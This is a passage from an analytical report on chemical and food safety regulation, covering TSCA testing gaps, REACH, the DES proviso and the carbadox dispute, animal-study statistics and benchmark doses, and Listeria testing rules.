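Thirteen years later, Roe, Pease and colleagues (1997) updated the estimate in *Toxic Ignorance*, a report for the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund. They drew a random sample of 100 chemicals from those that companies made or imported in amounts above 1 million pounds a year and that regulators had already singled out for attention. They searched public sources for the basic health tests that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development recommends for a first screening. For 71 of the chemicals, the public record did not include the full set. With a sample of this size, the true percentage for such chemicals could be about nine points higher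 or lower.

These 71 chemicals had undergone some testing. More than 90 percent of the sample had been tested for immediate poisoning, but 63 percent had not been tested for whether they cause cancer. Actual exposure made only a modest difference to testing. Of the 47 chemicals that factories reported releasing into the environment, 51 percent lacked the basic set of tests.

*Deciphering the Chemical Soup* (Lin 2010) reports that EPA looked at about 3,000 high-volume chemicals in 1998 and found a full set of basic public data for 7 percent and no public toxicity data for nearly half. The chemical manufacturers' association put the share with full data at 47 percent.

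None of the public counts distinguish chemicals that companies never tested from those whose results they kept private. Roe and colleagues asked two large manufacturers, Dow and DuPont, to check the scores of 17 chemicals. The companies agreed with 15 of the scores. Dow had private studies of one chemical, and DuPont pointed to a published study of another that the search had missed. Unpublished studies explained few of the gaps in this small check, though companies less willing to cooperate may have had more of them.

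### The Toxic Substances Control Act

Congress came close to making safety data a condition of sale. In *To Test or Not to Test*, Creager (2021) traces how the requirement disappeared. In December 1970 White House advisers circulated a bill that would have required companies to show that new chemicals met EPA's test standards. Commerce Department lawyers removed this requirement before the bill reached Congress. The Senate restored it in 1972 over the objections of the manufacturers' trade association, which warned that animal tests could delay a product by three or four years and cost $200,000. The House would not accept it. In 1976 Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in a form it had negotiated with the association.

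Under the Act, a company had to notify EPA at least 90 days before it began making a new chemical. The notice had to include any health data the company already had, but the company did not have to generate new data. If EPA took no action, the company could begin production.

Supporters of the Act had expected companies to include in their notices at least the results of a cheap test that Bruce Ames had developed at Berkeley. In the Ames test, researchers expose bacteria to a chemical and look for mutations, which can be a sign that the chemical causes cancer. In 1983 Michael Gough of the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, testified that such a test cost $1,000 to $2,000. Yet only 17 percent of notices included any results on mutations, and most had no toxicity information. More than 90 percent did include required details such as the chemical's identity and expected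 production. When a senator asked whether cost explained the missing tests, Gough said he didn't think so.

Before EPA could order tests on a chemical, it had to show that existing data were inadequate. It also had to show either that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk" or that people or the environment would be heavily exposed to it. For the roughly 60,000 chemicals already on the market, EPA had to order tests by issuing a formal rule, which according to Lin could take two to ten years. By 2009 it had required tests on only about 200 of them. EPA had ordered tests on five of the 71 chemicals in the 1997 sample that had gaps.

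EPA had to show a possible risk before it could order testing, which was hard to do without data, so companies that had no data were protected. The legal scholar Kevin Gaynor pointed out in 1977 that one positive Ames test might be enough to justify an order for much more expensive studies. A company could therefore spend $1,000 on a test and end up with a bill for hundreds of thousands. Wagner later extended her criticism from the courts to environmental legislation, arguing in *Commons Ignorance* (2004) that existing laws made the shortage of information worse. The Act did require companies to report evidence of substantial risks, a duty that EPA accused DuPont of breaching over the chemical PFOA, but companies could not report evidence they had never gathered.

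### The 2016 amendments and the dispute over them

In 2016 Congress rewrote much of the Act. EPA can now order tests directly instead of issuing a rule, and it no longer has to show a possible risk first if it needs the data to review a new chemical or evaluate an old one. EPA also has to reach a decision on each new chemical before production starts. If it has too little information to judge the risk, it must restrict the chemical until it has more. Missing data can therefore now delay a company's product and reduce its sales. But the law still sets no minimum list of tests for a notice, and it requires EPA to reduce animal testing.

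Experts on the Act disagree about how much this changed. Maria Doa, who used to lead chemical safety reviews at EPA, said the amendments turned a "largely ineffective" law into one with clear direction, according to an article reposted in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Republicans Want to Make It Easier for Companies to Use New Chemicals*. Five years after the change, Creager thought it was still unclear whether the new law would overcome the backlog of ignorance.

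In 2026 Congress began to consider another revision. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) would have EPA consider only uses that are intended, known or more likely than not to occur. According to a summary by Hill Heat (2026), EPA could order data only from methods that are technologically achievable, and would have to consider OECD-approved alternatives to animal tests. Bloomberg Law's *Lawmakers, Witness Clash Over Draft Bill Revising Chemicals Law* (2026) reported that the draft would also speed up decisions on new chemicals, and that the two parties took opposite views of it at a hearing.

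A Senate committee released a narrower draft in February that deals mainly with new chemicals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026). The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, counted three bills before Congress and supports reform. Faster reviews would help companies that have waited a long time, but they could also weaken the incentive to test if EPA had to approve a chemical before the agency had time to obtain data. That would depend on what the final law required EPA to do when data were missing.

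### Cost, free riding and fear

Companies may have left chemicals untested because tests are expensive, because the results would benefit their competitors, or because they feared what they would find. Wagner and Lin mention all three reasons, but the evidence only partly shows which ones applied.

Cost probably explains many of the missing long-term studies. By the mid-1990s a cancer study in animals cost $2 million to $4 million, which is a lot for a chemical with small sales. But cost is a poor explanation for the missing Ames tests. It also does not fit the National Research Council's finding that high-volume chemicals had no more data than low-volume ones, since a company with large sales can spread the cost of a test over more of them. When manufacturers of four chemicals complained about the price of two animal tests, EPA calculated that the price came to less than a tenth of one percent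 of annual sales revenue.

When several companies make the same chemical, each may wait for another to pay for a safety study, because a study showing the chemical is safe benefits them all. This free riding could explain gaps in the data on common solvents. It is a less convincing explanation for missing data on new chemicals, which usually have only one manufacturer at first.

Companies may have skipped the Ames test out of indifference rather than the fear that Gough's testimony seems to suggest, since even $1,000 is too much to pay for a test that brings no benefit. But chemical companies were already using the test routinely on potential products in the mid-1970s, according to a report in *Science* that Creager cites, which suggests more than indifference. Some may have kept the results out of their notices, dropped the chemicals that failed, or stopped testing once the Act made a bad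 result more damaging.

If companies were afraid, they probably feared further tests, delays and lawsuits more than a ban. In the Act's first 20 years, EPA restricted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals under its main power to do so, and in 1991 a court overturned its ban on most uses of asbestos. Steven Jellinek, who ran EPA's toxic substances office when the Act was new, recalled that nobody would abandon a major existing chemical over one positive mutation test.

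Wagner looked for the influence of lawsuits in data on 43 chemicals. She chose them from a federal list of toxic chemicals whose releases companies must report, keeping those that seemed to have little safety information and whose names she could search reliably. She counted the patents, safety studies and published court opinions that mentioned each chemical. There were typically 10 to 1,000 times as many patents as toxicity studies. If companies tested the chemicals that interested them most, chemicals with many patents should also have had many long-term animal studies. The correlation between the number of patents and the number of these studies was only 0.09, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

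The number of epidemiological studies, by contrast, correlated strongly with the number of court opinions (0.94). Wagner took this as a sign that research leads to lawsuits, but lawsuits also prompt research. After a 1979 study suggested a link between the morning-sickness drug Bendectin and birth defects, lawsuits multiplied, and scientists then studied the drug more. They came to think that it was at most a weak cause of birth defects, but by then the manufacturer had taken it off the market. Animal studies showed no correlation with litigation, which counts against Wagner's theory, although some courts give such studies little weight. A few notorious chemicals could also account for much of the correlation between epidemiological studies and court opinions.

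Wagner conceded that there was no way to prove that liability rules cause companies to avoid learning about hazards. A convincing study would compare companies before and after a change in liability that left their duty to test the same, and her data did not allow this comparison.

A legal duty to supply data has a much clearer effect. Companies that left mutation results out of their notices almost always filled in the items the law required. Drug makers, who must submit safety data to get approval, run mutation tests routinely and usually drop candidates that fail. Creager cites a finding that 7 percent of marketed drugs test positive for causing mutations, compared with 20 percent of commercial chemicals. Drug makers also test early, when a bad result means losing only one candidate among many.

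### No data, no market

The European Union's REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007, requires safety data for old chemicals as well as new ones. Under its "no data, no market" principle, a company may not make or import one tonne or more of a chemical a year unless it has registered the chemical and supplied the data. The deadlines for old chemicals ran from 2010 to 2018, and companies have registered more than 20,000 substances. To limit free riding, REACH requires companies that make the same chemical to register it jointly and share the cost of the data.

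The amount of data depends on how much each company makes or imports.

| Tonnes per company per year | Main health data required |
|---|---|
| Under 1 | No registration |
| 1 to 10 | Basic tests, including one for mutations in bacteria |
| 10 to 100 | Also a short repeated-dose study and a first screen for effects on reproduction |
| 100 to 1,000 | Also a 90-day study and a study of effects on the fetus |
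| Over 1,000 | Further reproductive and developmental studies, and in some cases a cancer study |

These thresholds keep costs in proportion to sales, but they leave gaps. Many old chemicals in the lowest registered band needed only physical and chemical data, with no new health tests. A company can also save money by staying just below a threshold. And a chemical that many companies each make in small amounts may reach a lot of people without needing the larger studies.

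Companies still have some incentive not to look for harm, even from the highest-volume chemicals. REACH calls for a long-term cancer study mainly when exposure is widespread and earlier tests have found signs such as mutations or precancerous changes. A bad result in a cheap test can therefore lead to an expensive one, as Gaynor warned about the American law, but European companies, unlike American ones, have to run the cheap test.

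Companies have often met the duty poorly. The European Chemicals Agency checks that every registration is complete, but it checks the quality of the data in only some. In 2018 it found important safety information missing from about three-quarters of the registrations it examined. That figure overstates the general problem, because the agency concentrates on files that look suspect. A broader review of high-volume chemicals by Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment found that about a third fell short on at least one requirement. Companies frequently replaced a test with an argument that it was unnecessary, for example because a similar chemical had already passed. Such comparisons can be sound, and they spare animals, but they also let a company supply the required paperwork without running a test that might reveal a hazard.

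## Tests too weak to find the hazard

A company that must test its product can still avoid finding a hazard if the law accepts a test that is unlikely to detect it. In 1962 Congress added an exception to the Delaney Clause for cancer-causing drugs given to farm animals. Farmers may use such a drug if an approved method finds no residue in the meat, milk or eggs, so a drug's legality can depend on how small a residue the method can detect. Similarly, a laboratory study with too few animals can miss a serious risk.

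### The DES proviso

The exception takes its name from diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that makes livestock grow faster. After 1958, FDA concluded that the Delaney Clause barred it from approving any cancer-causing additive to animal feed. Merrill explains that this had odd effects on competition. Companies that had obtained informal approval in the mid-1950s could keep selling their feed additives, while newcomers could not. Companies that sold similar drugs as implants could escape the food-additive law if FDA concluded that no residue was likely to reach food.

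The "DES proviso" lifts the Delaney Clause's ban if the drug does not harm the animals that receive it and FDA finds that "no residue" will turn up in food from them under methods the government has prescribed or approved. As Merrill pointed out, a residue that the approved test cannot detect is therefore legally not present, even if a more sensitive technique might detect it. In practice, the choice of method sets a tolerance, or permitted amount, for substances that the clause itself bans at any level.

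A federal appeals court took this reading in 1974 in a case about the drug DES, which FDA (2023) recounts in an order about another drug, carbadox. FDA had withdrawn its approvals of DES after the Department of Agriculture found residues with a method that FDA had not approved for the drug. The court overturned the withdrawals because FDA had not given the manufacturers proper notice of the results. It added that the Delaney Clause was "plainly inapplicable" when only an unapproved method had found residues. FDA could still act under its general duty to keep unsafe drugs off the market, and it relied on both that duty and the Delaney Clause when it later withdrew DES.

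Leonor Sullivan, a congresswoman from Missouri, foresaw this problem before the proviso passed. Her objection appears in the Office of Legal Counsel's *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* (1995), a Justice Department opinion interpreting the proviso. Sullivan reminded the House that farmers had treated chickens with a hormone thought to leave no residue. Later tests found a cancer-causing residue in the skin, and removing the birds from the market cost $10 million. New methods kept revealing residues that earlier tests had missed, she said, "but by then the damage is done." She moved to delete the proviso, but the House rejected her amendment by voice vote.

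Manufacturers had the opposite fear, that FDA would keep adopting more sensitive methods until every drug failed. Arthur Flemming, the cabinet secretary responsible for FDA, had answered them in May 1960, when he sent Congress the wording that became the proviso. He denied that his department planned a "never-ending search for more and more delicate methods of analysis" and said it would require a new method only when new science clearly showed the need. He also said that companies would remain responsible for developing the methods and supplying them to the government. This left test development to the companies, which had the most to lose from a sensitive test, although FDA had to approve the method.

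Detection methods improved, as both sides had expected. Merrill cites a newspaper report that chemists could detect no less than 50 parts per million in 1958 but could detect parts per trillion by 1978, an improvement of more than a millionfold. By then the FDA was trying to withdraw DES implants because they left residues that the methods of a decade earlier could not have detected.

The proviso covers only animals, and FDA was stricter about food packaging. In 1977 it banned plastic drink bottles that could release traces of acrylonitrile, a suspected carcinogen. The manufacturers argued that they could make bottles with no detectable release. FDA's commissioner replied that, given evidence that the chemical could diffuse out of the plastic, he could presume it reached the drink, whether or not a test could measure it. Under this reading, a manufacturer could gain nothing from a weak test,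 because a clean result did not prove that the chemical was absent. A federal appeals court sent FDA's decision back to the agency in 1979.

### From a cancer risk to a detection limit

Until 1977, FDA judged each animal drug separately and generally required that the best method available at the time find no residue. But it had approved some drugs with weaker methods, because the evidence that they caused cancer came only after they were on the market. A 1972 internal FDA memorandum listed 19 possibly carcinogenic drugs that had no adequate method for detecting residues.

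A "best available" standard gives a company little reason to improve its detection methods. If its laboratory finds a way to detect smaller residues, FDA may adopt the new method and the company's drug may fail. FDA therefore looked for a fixed standard based on the risk to consumers. In 1973 it proposed to accept a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100 million, and in its rule of February 1977 it relaxed this to 1 in a million.

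The 1977 rule did not fully remove the disincentive. According to Merrill, it was partly meant to relieve the constant pressure for more sensitive methods, but it still required companies to adopt any practicable method that exceeded FDA's standard. A federal court annulled the rule in 1978 because manufacturers had not had enough opportunity to comment on its scientific basis. FDA proposed the rule again in March 1979, dropping the requirement to adopt better methods without explaining why, and issued the final version in 1987.

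These "sensitivity of the method" rules derive a detection limit from a cancer risk. The company first tests the drug and its breakdown products in animals. From the tumour data, FDA estimates the concentration in the whole diet that would give an animal a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in a million. No experiment can observe such a small risk, so FDA has to extrapolate from much higher doses. The simplest way is a straight line. If 6,100 parts per billion in the diet gave tumours to 10 percent of rats, a risk 100,000 times smaller would correspond to a concentration 100,000 times lower, or 0.061 parts per billion. (One part per billion is a milligram in a tonne.)

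People do not eat only meat, so the residue allowed in a particular cut can be higher than the average allowed across the whole diet. FDA's figures for carbadox, a drug given to pigs, show this adjustment.

| Food | Carcinogenic residue at a risk of 1 in a million |
|---|---|
| Whole diet | 0.061 parts per billion |
| Muscle | 0.305 parts per billion |
| Liver | 0.915 parts per billion |
| Kidney and fat | 1.830 parts per billion |

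The limit for muscle is five times the limit for the whole diet, which fits a diet that is one-fifth muscle. The limit for liver is 15 times as high, because people eat less of it.

FDA next chooses a tissue to monitor, often one in which residues last longest, and a "marker residue" for inspectors to measure. The marker need not be the carcinogen, but the company must show how the two are related. Suppose that when the carcinogen in liver has fallen to its limit of 0.915 parts per billion, the marker is at 9 parts per billion. The company must supply a method that can reliably detect 9 parts per billion of the marker or less. If it cannot, FDA may not approve the drug. The label also sets a withdrawal period, which is how long before slaughter the farmer must stop giving the drug.

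Merrill notes that FDA considered the true risk far below 1 in a million, because its calculation assumed that a person eats the maximum residue every day for life and that meat makes up a third of the diet. He also expected most of the methods then approved to have difficulty reaching the required detection limits. The new standard called for better tests for the drugs those methods covered, even though it tolerated some risk.

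### A method no better than required

FDA and the Environmental Protection Agency asked the Justice Department in 1994 how much freedom the proviso left FDA. The department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that FDA may reject a method that is too insensitive to detect a significant risk, even if no better one exists. A company cannot demand approval based on a weak test, because the law requires the company to prove safety. The office also concluded that FDA need not switch to a more sensitive method whenever one becomes available.

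In its third answer, the Office of Legal Counsel called FDA's 1987 definition of "no residue" unlawful. Under that definition, meat counted as free of residue if the marker was at or below the level that corresponded to a risk of 1 in a million, even when the approved method detected it. But Congress had written "no residue", so any residue that the approved method detects disqualifies the drug, however small the risk. FDA changed its definition in 2002, and "no residue" now means that the approved method cannot detect the marker.

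The change gave companies a reason to prefer a less sensitive method. Under the 1987 rule, a more sensitive method did not hurt a company's drug, because residues below the safe level did not count against it. Since 2002 every detectable residue has counted, so a company with a more sensitive method must tell farmers to stop using the drug earlier, and farmers will pay less for a drug with a long withdrawal period.

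Under the present rule, a more sensitive test can add weeks to a drug's withdrawal period, as figures from the carbadox dispute show. An expert for the manufacturer estimated that desoxycarbadox, a cancer-causing breakdown product, falls to 0.915 parts per billion about 23 days after the last dose. It takes about 75 days to fall to 0.015 parts per billion, the lowest level a Canadian method can detect. If this substance were the marker and 0.915 were the safe level, the 1987 rule would have allowed a 23-day withdrawal period with either the Canadian method or one that detects nothing below 0.915. Under the present rule, the less sensitive method would still allow 23 days, but the Canadian method would require 75. Pigs usually go to slaughter at about six months old, so 52 extra days without the drug would matter to a farmer.

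Companies seeking approval, which FDA calls sponsors, therefore gain from a method that only just meets the requirement. This incentive follows from the wording of the rule, but it is much harder to establish whether any company has held back a better method because of it. The harm to consumers should be small if FDA has calculated the safe level correctly, since the residues that such a method misses carry a risk below 1 in a million. The Office of Legal Counsel observed that approving a method sensitive only to that level might have much the same practical effect as the definition it had rejected. FDA can also demand a more sensitive method, although Flemming's letter suggests that it would do so only for a good scientific reason.

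A minimum detection limit prevents the worst abuse, but it does not reward a company for using a more sensitive test. It also protects consumers only if the test measures a substance that tracks the hazard.

### Carbadox

Carbadox is an antimicrobial drug that farmers mix into pig feed to control dysentery and other gut infections and to make pigs grow faster. FDA first approved it in 1972. It causes cancer in mice and rats, so it can stay on the market only under the DES proviso. It breaks down in a pig's body into other substances, and at least two of these, desoxycarbadox and hydrazine, also cause cancer. FDA has judged that another, quinoxaline-2-carboxylic acid (QCA), does not.

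In January 1998 FDA approved a method that uses QCA as the marker. Based on the evidence it had then, FDA believed that the carcinogenic substances disappeared from edible tissue within 72 hours, while QCA remained for weeks. If so, the carcinogens would be gone well before QCA fell to a low level. FDA therefore did not ask Pfizer, which then owned the drug, for the data its rules normally require on the relationship between the marker and the carcinogenic residue. It set a tolerance of 30 parts per billion for QCA. In October 1998, after a study showed that QCA in liver fell below the tolerance within 42 days, FDA cut the withdrawal period for the drug when used alone from 70 days to 42.

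Later studies undermined the reasoning. Phibro Animal Health, which took over the drug in 2001, gave data to an international expert committee on food additives for a meeting in 2003. The data showed that desoxycarbadox was still measurable 15 days after the last dose, when sampling ended. The committee recommended withdrawing the international residue limit for carbadox, and the body that sets such limits agreed. The European Union, Canada and Australia have taken the drug off the market.

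FDA received summaries of the studies in 2005. It told Phibro that it needed data on how much carcinogenic residue remained when QCA was at 30 parts per billion. If QCA proved unsuitable, the company would have to find another marker. FDA and Phibro discussed this for about ten years. According to FDA, Phibro submitted several studies, but none had the right design. One that began in 2008, for example, measured QCA and desoxycarbadox but not the total residue. In 2011 FDA ordered the company to submit all the information it had on the question and received the full reports of the studies that the expert committee had seen.

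Much of the remaining dispute was about unidentified residues. FDA treats every residue of a cancer-causing drug as carcinogenic until it has judged otherwise. In the data behind the 1998 approval, the total residue after 70 days was 13.3 parts per billion, of which QCA made up 9.9 percent. The other 12 parts per billion were about 13 times the safe level for liver. Phibro argued that desoxycarbadox was the only carcinogen that mattered and that other intermediate products appeared "only fleetingly". FDA cited a 2022 study that identified six more breakdown products. That study's method could not detect anything below 20 parts per billion, so it could not show that these products had fallen to a safe level.

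Phibro's expert also calculated that if desoxycarbadox were the only concern, the QCA limit should be 28.49 or 28.61 parts per billion, depending on the data. FDA replied that even these figures were below the existing tolerance of 30. Liver with 29 parts per billion of QCA would pass inspection but, by the company's own calculation, contain too much desoxycarbadox. Phibro answered that the 42-day withdrawal period left a wide margin, since desoxycarbadox reached the safe level by day 23. But an inspector cannot tell from a liver test when the pig last ate the drug.

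FDA revoked the method in November 2023 and, on the same day, proposed to withdraw approval of the drug itself (*Proposal To Withdraw Approval of New Animal Drug Applications for Carbadox*, 2023). It had first proposed to withdraw the drug in 2016, but in 2020 it dropped that proposal and decided to deal with the method first. This order follows from the 1974 decision on DES, under which the Delaney Clause did not apply as long as an approved method found no residue, no matter how much other methods found.

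Carbadox stayed on the market after FDA revoked the method. FDA's *Questions and Answers Regarding Carbadox* explains that the drug remains legal until the agency withdraws the drug's approvals, and that the QCA tolerance of 30 parts per billion is still in force. FDA does not advise people to change what they eat in the meantime. Phibro asked for a hearing and sued. In *Phibro Animal Health Corporation v. Califf et al*, Judge John Bates (2024) dismissed the suit as premature because FDA had not yet ruled on the hearing request. A year later, the Consumer Federation of America's letter *Immediately Withdraw Approval of Carbadox* (2025), co-signed by other consumer and health groups, complained that FDA had still not acted. In the spring of 2026, farmers could still buy the drug, which was bringing Phibro about $22 million a year.

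None of this proves that a company chose a misleading test on purpose. FDA accepted QCA as the marker and waived its own data requirement for scientific reasons that seemed sound in 1998. The studies that cast doubt on the method came from the manufacturer, which gave them to the international committee. Pig farmers also value the drug. One survey of veterinarians put the cost of losing it at $5.3 billion over ten years. However, other commenters told FDA that swine dysentery is rare in American herds and that farmers can manage it without antibiotics.

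Phibro has pointed out that nobody has linked a case of cancer to carbadox in 50 years of use. That is weak evidence of safety, since doctors can rarely tell what caused a particular cancer.

The carbadox case shows that missing data can benefit a seller even when the seller bears the burden of proof. By law, FDA must withdraw a carcinogenic drug if no approved method shows that its residues are gone. But the drug stays on sale during the proceedings, which have already lasted a decade for carbadox. A well-designed study might justify keeping carbadox on the market or quickly end its sales, while an inconclusive one lets sales continue for longer. Phibro said at a public hearing in 2022 that it was willing to do further studies, but according to FDA, the company had submitted none by November 2023.

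### Too few animals

A feeding study can miss a hazard for the same reason a weak chemical test can. If a substance harms 1 percent of animals, there is a 61 percent chance that a study of 50 will include no cases, and even one or two cases would probably not be statistically significant.

Suppose that none of the animals in an untreated group develops a certain tumour, and that researchers compare them with the same number of treated animals using a common statistical test (Fisher's exact test, one-sided, at the 5 percent level). The result is significant only if at least five treated animals develop the tumour, whether each group has 25, 50, 100 or 500 animals. The table shows how often a study of each size would reach five.

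| Treated animals that truly get the tumour | 25 per group | 50 per group | 100 per group | 500 per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | under 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.3% | 56% |
| 5 percent | 0.7% | 10% | 56% | nearly 100% |
| 10 percent | 10% | 57% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 20 percent | 58% | 98% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Statisticians call these probabilities the power, or sensitivity, of a study. A test on a standard group of 50 animals will usually detect a substance that gives tumours to one animal in five, but about nine times out of ten it will miss a substance that affects one in 20.

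The test is even weaker when untreated animals develop the same tumour. If 5 of the 50 animals in the comparison group have it, researchers need 13 cases in the treated group, instead of 5, to show an effect. A company could therefore weaken its study without using fewer animals by choosing a strain of rat in which the tumour is already common.

A study that finds no harm shows only that the risk is probably below some limit. When *n* animals all stay free of tumours, researchers can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, or 6 percent for 50 animals. The same rule gives the figure of six million animals in Wagner's example, which the legal scholar Thomas McGarity has also used.

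Even a 1 percent risk is expensive to measure, and studies large enough to detect much smaller risks are not feasible. In the 1970s the FDA's toxicology research centre fed a known carcinogen to about 24,000 mice to find the dose that would give tumours to an additional 1 percent of them. International guidelines for cancer studies call for at least 50 animals of each sex at each dose. Companies that use 50 are therefore following normal scientific practice, and the size of their studies is little evidence of their motives. The guidelines also prevent a company from running a very small study and presenting it as adequate.

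High doses can largely make up for small groups. If the number of tumours rises in proportion to the dose, a dose 20 times as high turns a 1 percent effect into a 20 percent effect, which a group of 50 will almost always detect. A company that wanted a clean result would therefore gain more from keeping the doses low than from using a few fewer animals. Regulators usually expect the top dose to be close to the most the animals can tolerate, which also limits how far a company can lower the doses.

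### How the benchmark dose rewards larger studies

For most harms other than cancer, such as liver damage, regulators assume that a low enough dose is safe. They have traditionally estimated that dose from the "no observed adverse effect level" (NOAEL), the highest tested dose at which a study finds no significant increase in harm. They then divide this level by a safety factor, usually 100, to allow for differences between animals and people and among people.

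This procedure rewards weak studies. With fewer animals, a harmful dose is less likely to produce a statistically significant result, so the NOAEL tends to be higher and the company may add more of the substance to food.

Suppose a substance damages the liver in 5 percent of animals at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, 10 percent at 30 milligrams and 20 percent at 100, and that untreated animals never have this damage. The study will give a NOAEL of 30 or more about 90 percent of the time with 25 animals in each group, 39 percent of the time with 50, and 1 percent of the time with 100. A NOAEL of 30 leads to a permitted intake of 0.3 milligrams per kilogram a day, based on a dose that harms 10 percent of animals. A company that pays for a larger study is therefore likely to get a stricter limit.

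The statistician Kenny Crump proposed a remedy in 1984, the benchmark dose. Researchers fit a curve to the results at all the doses and read off the dose that would cause a chosen amount of harm, often a 10 percent extra risk. If *P*(*d*) is the share of animals harmed at dose *d*, the extra risk is

(*P*(*d*) − *P*(0)) / (1 − *P*(0))

The benchmark dose is the dose that would harm a set share of otherwise healthy animals. Regulators use the lower end of its confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, rather than the best estimate. A small study leaves more uncertainty, so its interval is wider and its lower end is at a lower dose.

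Suppose three studies each test a single dose of 30 milligrams per kilogram, which harms exactly 10 percent of the treated animals and none of the untreated ones. The best estimate of the benchmark dose is 30 milligrams per kilogram in each study. The table gives the lower limits on the benchmark dose, using the simple curve *P*(*d*) = 1 − *e*^(−*bd*), where *b* measures how potent the substance is.

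| Treated animals | Animals harmed | Highest plausible share harmed | Lower limit of the benchmark dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 28% | 9.5 mg per kg |
| 50 | 5 | 20% | 14 mg per kg |
| 100 | 10 | 16% | 18 mg per kg |

When a limit is based on the benchmark dose, a company that raises the number of treated animals from 20 to 100 can expect a limit nearly twice as high if the results stay the same. This gives it a commercial reason to run the larger study. The Environmental Protection Agency and the European Food Safety Authority both prefer the benchmark dose to the NOAEL where the data allow it.

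The benchmark dose cannot correct every weakness in a study. A company can still choose a species that does not react to the substance, or fail to examine the organ the substance damages. If no animal shows an effect at any dose, researchers have no curve to fit and generally fall back on the NOAEL, so a very small study may still benefit a company that hopes to find no effect.

The method also does little to change the incentive under the Delaney Clause, which bars FDA from permitting even a low dose of a substance found to cause cancer. Under the clause, a larger study can only make that finding more likely.

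## Zero tolerance for bacteria in food

A positive test for bacteria usually costs a company less than a finding under the Delaney Clause. A dye that causes cancer is permanently illegal, but a plant that finds dangerous bacteria in a batch of ham can destroy the batch, clean its machines and go on selling ham. In the profit model, the plant's loss is closer to the price of a repair than to the value of the product. The incentive to avoid testing should therefore be weaker, though a large recall can still cost tens of millions of dollars.

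Bacteria in food also provide the closest thing to a comparison of different safety rules. Two American agencies and the European Union each regulate *Listeria monocytogenes* differently. The United States also bans one dangerous type of *E. coli* from raw ground beef but lets plants sell most raw chicken that carries *Salmonella*.

### None in 25 grams

*Listeria monocytogenes* lives in soil, water and damp parts of food plants, and it can grow in a refrigerator. It causes listeriosis, a rare disease that mostly affects older people, pregnant women and their babies, and people with weak immune systems. Henderson (2026) reports in *FDA's Listeria Prevention Public Meeting* that 1,200 Americans fell ill with it in 2025 and that about one in five patients dies. Cooking kills the bacterium, but cooked food can pick it up again from a slicer or conveyor belt. The main danger is therefore ready-to-eat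 food such as deli meat, soft cheese and smoked fish, which people eat without cooking.

Since the late 1980s, American regulators have allowed no detectable *Listeria monocytogenes* in a 25-gram sample of ready-to-eat food. The Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) enforces this for meat and poultry, and FDA for most other foods. Food that fails is legally "adulterated" and may not be sold. As with animal drug residues, "zero" means none that the test can detect, and 25 grams is a tiny part of a batch that may weigh several tonnes.

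If a 25-gram sample tests positive, the whole lot is adulterated, according to an FSIS directive to inspectors (FSIS, 2014), which says a lot is usually everything a line produces between one complete cleaning and the next. Other lots may be lost too if they share a ready-to-eat ingredient or reused brine. If a swab from a surface that touches food tests positive, all the food that passed over that surface is also adulterated. If the food has already left the plant, the company faces a recall and possibly lawsuits.

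Since February 2013, FSIS has required plants to hold the food it samples until the results arrive. This prevents recalls after government tests, but the company still loses the lot if the test is positive. Plants may limit the loss by making a smaller lot on the day an inspector takes a sample. FSIS also concluded from its sampling data that some plants may temporarily change their production or cleaning routines on those days, which can make the government's sample unrepresentative.

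### Two agencies and one bacterium

A food plant can test its food or its surfaces for *Listeria*. Swabbing surfaces is often more useful, because the bacteria can survive for years in a crack or a drain and contaminate food only occasionally. Most swab tests detect any species of *Listeria*. Nearly all of these species are harmless to people, but they thrive in the same conditions as the dangerous one, so a positive result is a warning that it may be present too. FDA and FSIS came to different views on the consequences a company should face for a positive result on a surface that touches food.

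Under draft guidance that FDA published in 2008, a company that found any *Listeria* on a surface that touches food had to identify the species or assume it was the dangerous one, *L. monocytogenes*, and had to hold its food while it waited for the result. In a 2016 article in Quality Assurance Magazine, officers of two food trade associations argued that this discouraged companies from swabbing. They also quoted FDA's own concern that its advice "may have discouraged the development of robust Listeria control programs". FDA did not estimate how many tests companies had skipped.

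FDA's draft guidance *Control of Listeria monocytogenes in Ready-To-Eat Foods* (2017) tries to encourage swabbing. It recommends that even the smallest plants swab at least five surfaces that touch food, and five that do not, on each production line. Plants should swab several hours into production, when bacteria have had time to emerge from their hiding places. It also recommends swabbing about once a week if the plant's food lets *Listeria* grow, and about once a month otherwise. Plants that always get negative results should swab different places.

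The first positive for *Listeria* species now calls for cleaning and retesting but does not by itself lead to a recall. Repeated positives on a surface that touches food can still force the company to stop production and hold its product. Zero tolerance applies if the company finds *Listeria monocytogenes* itself on such a surface.

FSIS had taken a different approach in 2003, after two outbreaks. Hot dogs and possibly deli meats from a single plant had caused 101 illnesses, 15 adult deaths and six stillbirths or miscarriages in an outbreak that began in 1998. Turkey deli meat caused another 29 illnesses in 2000. FSIS first proposed that plants test surfaces unless they had other proven controls, according to its *Control of Listeria monocytogenes in Ready-to-Eat Meat and Poultry Products* (2003). The final rule lets plants choose among three levels of control for meat exposed to the plant's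 environment after cooking. The table also gives the testing frequencies FSIS suggests in its guidelines.

| The plant's controls | Must it test surfaces that touch food? | Suggested frequency per line |
|---|---|---|
| A treatment that kills *Listeria* after cooking, and an ingredient or process that slows its growth | No | Twice a year |
| Only one of these | Yes, if it relies on slowing growth | Four times a year |
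| Cleaning alone | Yes | Monthly, rising to weekly for large makers of deli meat and hot dogs |

Under the 2003 rule, a swab that is positive for *Listeria* species does not automatically condemn the food. The plant need not identify the species, but it must correct the problem. A maker of deli meat or hot dogs that relies on cleaning alone must hold its product if a follow-up swab is also positive. Because a first positive has limited consequences, plants should be more willing to swab. But the rule requires plants to share data about their *Listeria* controls with FSIS, so they cannot count on keeping bad results private.

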